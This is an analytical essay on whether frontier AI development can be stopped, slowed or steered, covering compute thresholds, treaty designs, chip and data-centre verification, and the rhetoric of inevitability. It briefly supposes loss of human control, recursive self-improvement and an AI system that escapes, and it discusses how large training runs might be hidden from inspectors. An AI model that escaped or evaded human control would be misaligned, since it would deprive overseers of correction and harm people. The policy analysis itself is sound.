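# Claims that frontier AI cannot be stopped, and their effect on governance coalitions

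## Frontier AI and what its governance requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Many people in industry, government and research say that nobody can stop that work, and some say that nobody can even slow it. Others want laws and treaties that would limit it. Such limits need support from voters, companies, legislators and governments, most of whom will want some reason to think the effort can succeed before they commit to it. If the claim that AI is unstoppable is true, the limits are a waste of effort. Repeating the claim may also discourage people from trying, which could help make it come true.

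### Who builds it, and from what

Current systems are very large neural networks, which get their abilities from training on huge amounts of text, code and images rather than from hand-written rules. They are called "general-purpose" because one model can draft a contract, fix software and plan an experiment. Their abilities are improving quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei writes that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, so he has a stake in how AI progress is described, but he is also well placed to know about it.

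Lawmakers usually define frontier AI by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because "most capable" is too vague. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier AI as the models with the most training compute yet, of a kind that may also threaten national security. He gives 10^26 operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers who train models above the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold and 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what regulators care about, but they often learn a model's capabilities after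 training or even after release, whereas a developer knows the size of a training run in advance.

Belfield estimated that only five to ten firms can afford to work at this scale. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, describes a short supply chain in which companies such as Google and OpenAI build the models, Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the data centres. Most of the developers are in the United States and China. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) estimates that the best American models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

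Frontier AI development depends on chips, data centres, electricity and skilled people. Chips are the tightest bottleneck. Belfield found that only one to three companies can do the job at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for the controlled goods of the nuclear trade. Data centres and electricity come next. Belfield projected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, with tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people. Skilled people are harder to count, but Chatham House lists a shortage of them among Europe's handicaps in AI and reports that regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the companies.

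Belfield draws the hopeful conclusion that a government can find and inspect something so large, expensive and physical. He openly assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute in a few places. His case would weaken a good deal if better algorithms made small training runs powerful, or if developers learned to spread one run across many modest sites. It also doesn't help with models that already exist. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's "weights", and nobody can recall them once they are outside the developer's control.

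### Stopping, slowing and steering

People use "stop" loosely in this debate, which causes much confusion. Stopping frontier AI would mean that nobody trains systems more capable than the existing ones, either for a period (a pause) or permanently (a ban). Slowing it would mean that capabilities keep rising, but at a lower rate than they otherwise would. Steering it would mean setting rules for how developers build, test and use their systems, without aiming for a particular rate of progress. Someone can consistently think that stopping is impossible but slowing and steering are practical, as Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing that developers must slow down.

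The mildest serious proposal is a mandatory test before release. Anthropic's version, from June 2026, would require qualified third parties to examine each model for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that failed. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that Amodei based the idea on the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they fly.

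A test at release would miss a dangerous model that a company trains and uses internally but never sells. Other proposals therefore apply earlier. Belfield suggested that developers first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe (operators of nuclear plants already do this), and eventually wait for approval. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes that companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one in-house, and that regulators be able to block either step.

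That essay also proposes limits on the speed of AI development. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and the worry is "recursive self-improvement", a loop in which each AI system builds its successor with no human involved. Amodei would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the wait. He would also have regulators hold back any model that crosses a set capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety, though he does not propose values for the thresholds.

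Amodei's rules might not slow AI development. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told reporters that the waiting periods were too short and that progress could still accelerate dramatically. His objection is reasonable, because the rules would slow development only if they require a slower pace than developers would otherwise keep, and without the thresholds nobody can tell whether they do.

Finke examines a blunter measure, a treaty that caps the number of operations any party may use to train a model. He says this would not pause development, even if the cap were lower than what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The parties could raise the cap in stages as they became satisfied about safety, and a high enough cap would effectively end the treaty.

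Some proposals would cap AI capabilities or ban certain systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, have called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI that exceeds human intellectual ability. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban such systems in the United States and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. A national ban binds the firms of one country, but the most far-reaching proposal is a treaty that halts development everywhere. In one design that Finke cites, member states would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them could halt development by withholding its key.

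The three categories overlap in practice. A two-month safety test also delays a model by two months, and an agency that can block a model can stop it for good. The distinction still matters for judging claims about inevitability, because evidence that nobody can stop AI is often not evidence that nobody can slow or steer it.

### Coalitions and binding agreements

A governance coalition is the set of governments, firms, legislators and public groups whose joint support a rule needs to pass and last.

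Public concern provides the political reason to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 US midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This figure combines fear of AI with annoyance at nearby data centres, and that annoyance is not a mandate for a treaty. Legislators decide whether to turn such concern into law, and more than two dozen members of the House, from both parties, have formed a caucus on AI safety.

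Firms matter to AI governance because they hold the information it needs. Chatham House observes that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate private models on their own. Firms also lobby, and their leaders' writing is a poor guide to which policies the firms support. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised Amodei's November essay but pointed out that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

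Countries form the last layer, and only they can conclude treaties. The United States and China matter far more than the rest. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI).

The coalition is meant to produce a binding agreement, which creates legal duties, rather than a voluntary pledge. The agreement could be a statute, which binds the firms in one jurisdiction, or a treaty, which binds states that must then bind their own firms. Either way, it needs enough participants, a way to check on them, and penalties for cheating.

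A treaty capping AI training runs has enough members when the states outside it cannot overtake those inside. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that a few weaker states stay out. He then considers what happens if one of the weaker states begins to catch up, acquiring the chips for a training run at the treaty's cap and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A member that gave four months' notice of withdrawal when building began would be free of the treaty by the time the outsider could train anything, so Finke recommends a notice period of that length. If the treaty had no exit clause, members might still be able to leave. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal from such a treaty, but a state can plead a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances,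 and Finke thinks that a rival's sudden arrival at the frontier might well qualify.

Verification lets parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For frontier AI, this mostly means detecting large training runs. Belfield's proposals include a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity number, random audits of who holds the chips, and inspections of data centres. Another method, which he takes from earlier work, is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns whether the chip is in use without learning what it is computing. Experts disagree about whether such checks would be good enough. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that independent auditors could verify limits on frontier development, while Chatham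 House judges that China cannot accept outside access to its model weights.

Belfield would penalize cheating by restricting access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate them, and a country without a certified regulatory regime could not import them. Great powers have fewer options against each other. Violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, but Finke, taking the pessimistic case, assumes that no member can physically halt another's development. In that case, the main deterrent for a great power is the damage to its reputation.

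### What exists in December 2026

No treaty limits frontier development. The European Union's AI Act, finalised in 2024, places binding duties on developers, alongside a non-binding code of practice for general-purpose models. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and states have legislated first. Tam's survey *United States* describes four state measures: California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", discussed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier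 AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026).

The international declarations of autumn 2026 do not change that picture. Signatories of the Paris call for AI safety and security, including Canada, France, Anthropic and OpenAI, promise some independent testing and early warning of serious incidents. The call is voluntary, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. According to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026), the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other countries signed in November, concerns the protection of AI technology and supply chains. The United States and China have opened a dialogue, expect to exchange testing practices through it, and have agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents,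 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Their leaders also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks records this.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, but he also said that it is too late to ask for a safety pause, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). That concession may help win support for the convention, because it spares governments an argument they expect to lose. It may also make a coalition harder to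 build, because governments that hear a sponsor of the treaty give up on a pause may doubt that weaker limits would fare any better.

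## What "inevitable" can mean

When Balakrishnan said that it is too late to ask for a safety pause, he may have meant that the technology has already spread too far, that inspectors could not police a pause, or just that governments would refuse one. Different evidence would refute each claim. People who call frontier AI "inevitable" or "unstoppable" may mean any of at least six claims, and they often shift from one that is easy to defend to one that is harder to defend.

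### Six claims that share the word

The most modest claim is that somebody will eventually build AI far more capable than today's. It specifies no date or builder. Even Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, an essay against claims of inevitability, grants that this is reasonable, because evolution produced the brain without planning ahead, physics seems to allow something better, and in the long run "smart, fast, and cheap will outcompete dumb, slow, and expensive". The claim would be false if researchers hit a permanent technical barrier, humanity died out first, or a ban stayed in force forever. But nobody could show that it was false, because a believer can always answer that it just hasn't happened yet. The claim is therefore nearly useless for deciding what to do this decade.

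A bolder claim is that nobody who can build frontier AI will hold back, because the rewards are too large. Upadhyaya (2026), in *AI*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation subtitled "Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)", writes that "the economic, military, and geopolitical incentives are too strong". This would be wrong if a developer or government that could continue gave up a large advantage, or if a law changed the rewards. Fines, liability and export controls all alter incentives, and that is much of what regulation is for. So anyone who says the incentives are too strong has to mean that they would stay too strong under any law that could pass.

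The replaceability claim is that if one developer or country holds back, another will do the same work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, sums up the industry's version as "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will". The claim is wrong if the rivals lack the chips, money or people, or if they would also hold back once the leader did. It also needs to specify how long replacement would take. If the best Chinese models are seven months behind, as Finke estimates, an American halt would delay the frontier by about seven months, and by more if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances. The claim also assumes that one party stops alone, so it doesn't apply to a treaty that gets rivals to stop together.

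Irreversibility claims are about what people have already done, and are usually phrased as "the genie is out of the bottle". *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes the line "going back is not an option" from the manifesto of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible. The claim is true of a model whose weights are public, but false of one that users can reach only through a company's servers, because the company can switch it off. It doesn't apply to models that nobody has trained yet. The manifesto stretches the claim to cover "technocapitalism", the joint workings of markets and technology, which, unlike a model, has no release date.

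Other people accept that governments could pass rules but deny that the rules would work. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that regulators see too little of a complex economy, which makes "accurately controlling a dynamically shifting chaotic process practically impossible". A reliable method of detecting large training runs would refute the claim that no rule on frontier AI is enforceable. The claim would be true if a lone genius could build superintelligence on a laptop, but Borretti points out that companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars to push the frontier slightly forward.

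Finally, some people predict that governments won't act, even though they could. Upadhyaya fears this, writing that "the risk is that governance will arrive too late". The prediction that governments won't act at all is already false, because the European Union and several American states have passed binding laws. It could still be true that no government that matters will pass strong enough rules in time. An official who predicts this is partly predicting her own conduct. The AI Now Institute complains that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands".

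None of the six claims establishes the others. Someone can accept that published weights cannot be recalled and that superintelligence will arrive one day, and still think that the United States and China could enforce a ten-year limit on training runs. Engineers could also design a perfect inspection scheme that no government adopts.

### Whether, when, by whom and how safely

Borretti thinks the main confusion is about time. "Inevitable" covers the entire future, and given enough time almost anything happens, including human extinction. A speaker can therefore argue, perhaps correctly, that machines will outthink people within a million years, and then conclude that we might as well build them now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that since he will die someday, he may as well die today. He proposes calling an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. "Superintelligence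 is 10-inevitable" is a definite claim, and he thinks it is false.

A claim that a technology is inevitable can leave open when it arrives, who builds it and how safe it is. Suppose that superintelligence is 100-inevitable but not 10-inevitable. Then nobody can prevent it for good, but governments may still be able to decide whether it comes in the 2030s or the 2090s, and those sixty years could be enough to learn how to control it. The prediction would come true whether the builder was an inspected company, a secret military programme or an international consortium, and whether or not the system was safe. Perhaps passenger flight was bound to come once engines were light enough, but the accident rate still depended on engineers, airlines and inspectors.

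Borretti argues against short-run inevitability by pointing to how few people are involved. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, with researchers who move back and forth between employers. (Belfield's count is higher because it used a looser test, whether a firm could afford the work.) Borretti considers only America and China to be in the race, and he asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" This is a good reply to people who say that no rule is enforceable, because inspectors would have few places to visit, but it is weak evidence about whether governments will send inspectors.

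Borretti also says that the AI companies have "little political power" to oppose regulation. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed basic documentation and review duties on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of the industry fought the bill as hard as they could, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to oppose it, and the governor vetoed it. Borretti also notes that the companies all adopted the same methods in the same years, from scaling up the initial training to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If so, his observation helps his opponents, because losing any one company might have changed little, as the replaceability claim predicts.

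### From "if no one acts" to "whatever anyone does"

Much of the case for inevitability starts from a trend. Models are improving, investment is growing, and this will probably continue if nobody interferes. The trend supports the claim that developers will build much more capable AI if no one tries to stop them. To call this inevitable is to make the stronger claim that they will build it even if someone does try. The trend isn't evidence for that, because it doesn't show whether an attempt to stop them would fail.

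People sometimes argue that frontier AI is inevitable by forecasting that nobody will act to stop it. If the forecast is right, developers will build the AI, but it doesn't follow that they would build it whatever anyone did. This difference matters to a government deciding whether to join a coalition. Joining is pointless if no action could stop development, but it may well be worthwhile if governments are holding back because they expect others to do the same. To show that AI would be built whatever anyone did, someone would have to go through the available actions, from chip controls to a treaty, and show that each would fail.

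A prediction that something will happen unless people act is a warning rather than a claim of inevitability, though readers can miss the difference. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants a global halt or strict limits. The others are by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms to marginalised groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic" because it depicts catastrophe as virtually certain without drastic intervention. But they also report that MIRI sees a narrow window for action and proposes an international "off switch", so MIRI does not believe that AI is impossible to stop. They find determinism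 in DAIR's text too, because it predicts worse inequality unless people resist. By that standard, any warning of what will happen unless people act would be deterministic.

Oldenburg and Papyshev do have a reasonable point that the condition in MIRI's "unless" is demanding. If only swift and unified action by the world's governments can avert disaster, a reader who considers such action hopeless will conclude that disaster is coming. It is unknown how many readers reach that conclusion. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text from each camp and did not study either text's audience.

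A threat can also sound like an inevitability claim. When a company tells legislators that research will move abroad if they pass a bill, it is describing its own future decision as if it had no control over it. Legislators then need to judge whether the company would really leave, given the cost of moving its staff and data centres.

The AI Now Institute treats inevitability largely as sales talk. It observes that AI companies constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away, and that these assertions are "central to their sales pitch for investment". The investment pays for data centres, so belief in the product helps to bring it about. The companies' financial interest is a good reason to discount their testimony, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. For evidence that they are, the institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in 2025, in which 76% thought that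 scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That evidence looks weaker now that, by Amodei's account, models write most of the code at the major AI companies. Even if the researchers are right about AGI, governments would still have to decide what to do about the systems that companies can build.

### Technological determinism

Many of these claims rest on technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result instead of choosing it. In the strong version, each invention makes the next one possible and profitable, and inventors and governments affect only the details. In a weaker version, technology puts pressure on societies, which can resist if they accept some disadvantage. The weaker version is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply that any outcome is inevitable.

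Oldenburg and Papyshev trace the doctrine through the history of AI. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. I. J. Good then described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly improves itself, and Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later claimed that machines were bound to surpass human intelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. All four governments used this to justify leadership and intervention. So officials who think that AI is inevitable may decide to fund more of it rather than do nothing.

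Effective accelerationists hold the doctrine in an unusually pure form. According to Mother Jones, they regard faster innovation as both a moral good and an inevitability. The *Notes* try to derive this from thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and that this tendency produced first life, then intelligence, then capitalism. They conclude that the universe favours ever smarter civilisations. Even if the physics were right, it would only establish a tendency over very long periods, so nobody could use it to predict whether a bill will pass Congress or what the bill would do.

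Borretti objects to such arguments because the same trend lines could lead to several mutually exclusive futures. People might enhance their own bodies and minds or upload their minds to computers, and a trend that fits all of these futures can't make any one of them necessary. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objects more broadly in a Carnegie Council interview that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. That is true, but the people making those decisions may still be unable to change the outcome individually, just as no driver in a traffic jam can end it. The defensible part of determinism is the suspicion that AI developers are in a similar position. Whether they are depends on whether they and their governments can coordinate.

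The accelerationists seem unsure that AI is unstoppable. They complain in the *Notes* that over-regulation "slows down progress", which it could not do if governments were powerless. Perhaps they mean that regulators can't steer technology accurately towards a chosen goal but can still do plenty of damage. That position is coherent, but it concedes that governments can slow AI down.

### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

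The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) identified three kinds of argument that people have used against political and social reform since the French Revolution. He described them in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that became part of his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*. The futility thesis is that a reform will achieve nothing, because the deep structures of society will stay as they are. The perversity thesis is that it will achieve the opposite of what the reformers want. The jeopardy thesis is that it may well work but will endanger something valuable that people have already won.

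All three turn up in debates about AI. The claim that a cap on training runs would change nothing, because someone else would carry on, is a futility argument. The eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 made a jeopardy argument when they said they were "very concerned about the effect this legislation could have" on California's innovation economy. Their argument assumes the bill would have an effect, so it is not a claim of inevitability. The AI Now Institute makes a perversity argument when it says that warnings about human extinction make AI look all-powerful, and so encourage adoption and strengthen the companies the warnings were supposed to restrain. The institute is critical of the industry, which fits Hirschman's remark that reactionaries are not the only people who make such arguments.

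Hirschman noted that it is hard to argue both that a reform will have no effect and that it will badly backfire, so different critics usually make the two arguments. Effective accelerationists make both. Their manifesto says the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", and the *Notes* call top-down control "ultimately counter-productive".

Claims that AI is unstoppable don't fit the futility thesis well, though. Hirschman's critics of reform said that nothing really changes beneath the surface, whereas people who call AI inevitable say that nobody can prevent a change. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, reports that Hirschman's book also covers the errors of progressives, including arguments from "the futility of seeking to impede the march of history", which are a closer match. Both kinds of argument imply that trying to limit AI is pointless.

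Dunn also explains why futility is a weak argument on its own. People are discouraged to hear that their actions will have no effect, but this is a less compelling reason to hold back than hearing that the effects will be terrible. If an AI treaty were merely useless, a government could sign it to please voters and lose very little. Opponents of restraint therefore tend to add that it does harm, usually because the country that restrains itself will fall behind. According to the AI Now Institute, President Trump has presented regulation as a sure way for the United States to lose the AI race. The combined argument, that restraint won't stop AI and will hand the lead to China, is much more persuasive, and it depends heavily on the replaceability claim.

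Hirschman suspected that disparaging a project could help destroy it. From the late nineteenth century, many writers belittled parliaments and majority rule, though few proposed an alternative. Italian social scientists insisted that democracy would change nothing. If these writers share the blame for the collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars, Hirschman said, they produced "history's most striking instance of the self-fulfilling prophecy". He acknowledged that this is easy to argue with hindsight. Those democracies had many other troubles, and nobody can say how much the writers contributed to their collapse.

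### Unstoppable but steerable

Upadhyaya's commentary combines several of these claims. She cites more than $100 billion of private AI investment in the United States, faster gains on tests of AI ability, and Chinese models that are closing the gap. This is good evidence that the incentives are strong and that AI will keep advancing if nobody acts, but it doesn't show that the incentives would make a law fail. She adds that "our adversaries will not slow down", a replaceability claim for which she gives no separate argument. She also writes that "We cannot and should not try to stop AI development", which mixes a claim about what is possible with one about what is desirable, though the second would hardly matter if stopping were impossible.

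She thinks governments can still steer AI. She wants the United States and India to agree on capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny, require rigorous safety tests above them, limit the use of AI in especially sensitive areas, and treat chips and data centres as strategic infrastructure. This is consistent with her view that the incentives are too strong to resist, as long as the rules place little burden on developers. But if a test delays a model by several months, or a threshold keeps it out of a lucrative market, the same incentives will work against those rules too. She needs to explain why states can overcome the incentives to impose a test but not to impose a slowdown. Perhaps a test burdens developers much less. That is plausible for a short test and less so for a strict threshold, and it would mean that stopping AI is harder than steering it, which is a much weaker claim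 than that AI cannot be stopped.

Borretti makes a version of the mistake he criticises. He argues that if AI outcompetes people at every job, states will eventually have no reason to keep them alive, and that no laws or institutions could change this. He calls it "a problem that has no solution" and says that a world in which people are economically useless will become, "in the fullness of time", a world without people. This is a futility argument about institutions, and it relies on the same undated future he rejects from believers in superintelligence. He may still be right that governments should prevent superintelligence. But he needs to say how many years the decline would take and why each safeguard would fail, just as someone who calls superintelligence inevitable needs to give a date and explain why each limit would fail.

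## The argument that development cannot be stopped, premise by premise

The most developed case that governments cannot stop frontier AI is *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Steven Koonin is a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. Unlike Upadhyaya's commentary, his paper gives an account of why the incentives to build AI would defeat a treaty.

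He first sets aside rules on how people use AI, such as in hiring, lending or medicine. Governments already make such rules, and he thinks they can work. He objects to limits on development, meaning the research and large training runs that produce the next generation of models.

### Koonin's case

His first premise is that nobody can verify limits on training the way inspectors verify limits on nuclear work. A bomb programme needs enrichment plants or reactors, and material that has to be mined and processed, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has sites to visit and stocks to count. AI developers need chips that are on general sale and data centres that look the same whether they are training a language model or forecasting the weather. The methods are in published papers, and the finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy in seconds.

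His second premise is that states abandon agreements that deprive them of a strategic advantage. Climate agreements have disappointed because cutting emissions is expensive, and he expects agreements on AI to be harder, because a state that complied while a rival cheated would lose military power as well as money. The temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more useful in war. Koonin also thinks the burden would be uneven, because outsiders could see whether an open democracy was complying, while for an authoritarian state compliance would in practice be "optional".

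The third premise is about domestic politics. Giving up better AI would deprive ordinary people of faster drug development, better diagnoses and higher crop yields, whereas they noticed no loss from giving up nuclear weapons. The opponents of restraint would therefore be oncologists and farmers rather than arms makers, and Koonin doubts that any administration could hold out against them indefinitely.

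He also relies on the replaceability claim, though he doesn't list it as a premise. He writes that dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions pursue frontier development, and that a company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad or publish its model.

A permanent worldwide ban would have to overcome all of these obstacles, so the argument is strong against such a ban even if each premise is only partly true. It is weaker against more modest aims such as delay, because a treaty that collapsed after five years would still have delayed development for that long.

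### What inspectors could see

Koonin's example of an undetectable project is training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster of chips (parameters are the numbers in a model's file). He says nobody could tell it apart from a weather-forecasting job. Meta released a model of that size, Llama 2-70B, in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training it took about 8 × 10^23 operations. It estimates 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 600 times as many, though Epoch labels the Grok 4 figure speculative.

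*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing limits on AI. Four of them would ban training runs above a set size, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run the size of Llama 2-70B's would be legal under all four, and only the strictest would require approval for it, though training a 70-billion-parameter model on much more text could exceed the lowest cap. Koonin is therefore right that a small run on rented chips is hard to spot, but these proposals would mostly leave such runs legal.

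A run on the scale of Grok 4's is much harder to hide. Analysts often count AI chips in units of Nvidia's H100. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum, such a run would take almost four years on 10,000 of them and nearly five months on 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the larger cluster would cost about $3 billion in chips alone. Koonin's claim that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" can't be true of a project like this. Renting the chips wouldn't hide the run either, because the cloud company would know how many it had rented out and to whom.

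Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. These data centres are recognisable because they need cooling towers or large chiller plants that would look odd on such small buildings. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

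Those findings assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is, hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. This gap is serious because, on the same assumption about chip speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in four months. That is twice what it took to train GPT-4, though less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

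Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* argues that a global ban would be unenforceable because chips circulate far more freely than nuclear materials, but Belfield found the AI supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Both can be right, because Belfield's point concerns new chips and Quillette's applies best to chips already sold. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Of the 20.2 million existing AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for several very large hidden clusters, although the chips would age and their owners couldn't easily replace them.

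Koonin's better point is that a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. Most of the proposals therefore put the checks inside. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities, where inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording what passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that neither government has to trust chips supplied by the other. Someone would still have to work out from these recordings whether the operator had obeyed the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors cut the power if doubts remained.

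These verification methods aren't ready. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, acknowledges that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo describes building such tools while asking companies and governments which claims they most need to check. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after an inspector found a violation. They also concede that legal and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before any technical limit does.

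Koonin's premise therefore needs rewording. Governments probably can verify limits on the largest training runs if the states involved admit inspectors, but they probably cannot verify limits on small runs even with inspectors. Whether China or the United States would admit them is a political question that can't be settled by satellite studies.

### Shrinking training runs

The dividing line between large and small runs also moves, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released 21 months later, scored 133 with less than a sixth of the compute. This comparison implies the compute needed for GPT-4's level fell almost threefold a year. A single pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, and DeepSeek may have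 benefited from studying larger models, but the compute needed is clearly falling.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would take 4 × 10^25 in a little over two years. Ten thousand hidden H100s could complete that run in four months. Two years later, 1,000 chips would be enough, and they would not be detectable by satellite. If this rate of improvement continues, inspections could delay a given level of capability for a few years but not for decades.

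A treaty could try to slow the improvement itself. The MIRI draft would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. Research is much harder to police than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests checks such as reviewing training data for forbidden improvements, but says that some of the methods need further research before anyone can use them, and that chip monitoring works only for chips that inspectors have found. Koonin's remark that the knowledge is already public applies most strongly here. Researchers usually need many chips to test an idea at scale, though, so a cap on training might slow their progress even without a research ban, but nobody knows by how much.

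A cap of 10^27 operations is relatively easy to check, but it allows models beyond today's. A cap of 10^24, which Scher and colleagues favour, would keep AI further from danger, but someone with 1,000 H100s could exceed it in about a month. They say their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Delay therefore makes Koonin's first premise more accurate, and governments tend to delay when they believe him.

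### What a rival's restraint is worth

Koonin considers what a state gives up by accepting limits but largely ignores what it gets in return. He describes the disadvantage of accepting limits "while adversaries proceed unconstrained". If the adversary is bound too, each government gives up its own next model but doesn't have to face its rival's. A government that fears Chinese cyberweapons might well accept that exchange. One that fears losing control of AI has even more reason to accept it, because it wouldn't matter much which country had built the system that escaped.

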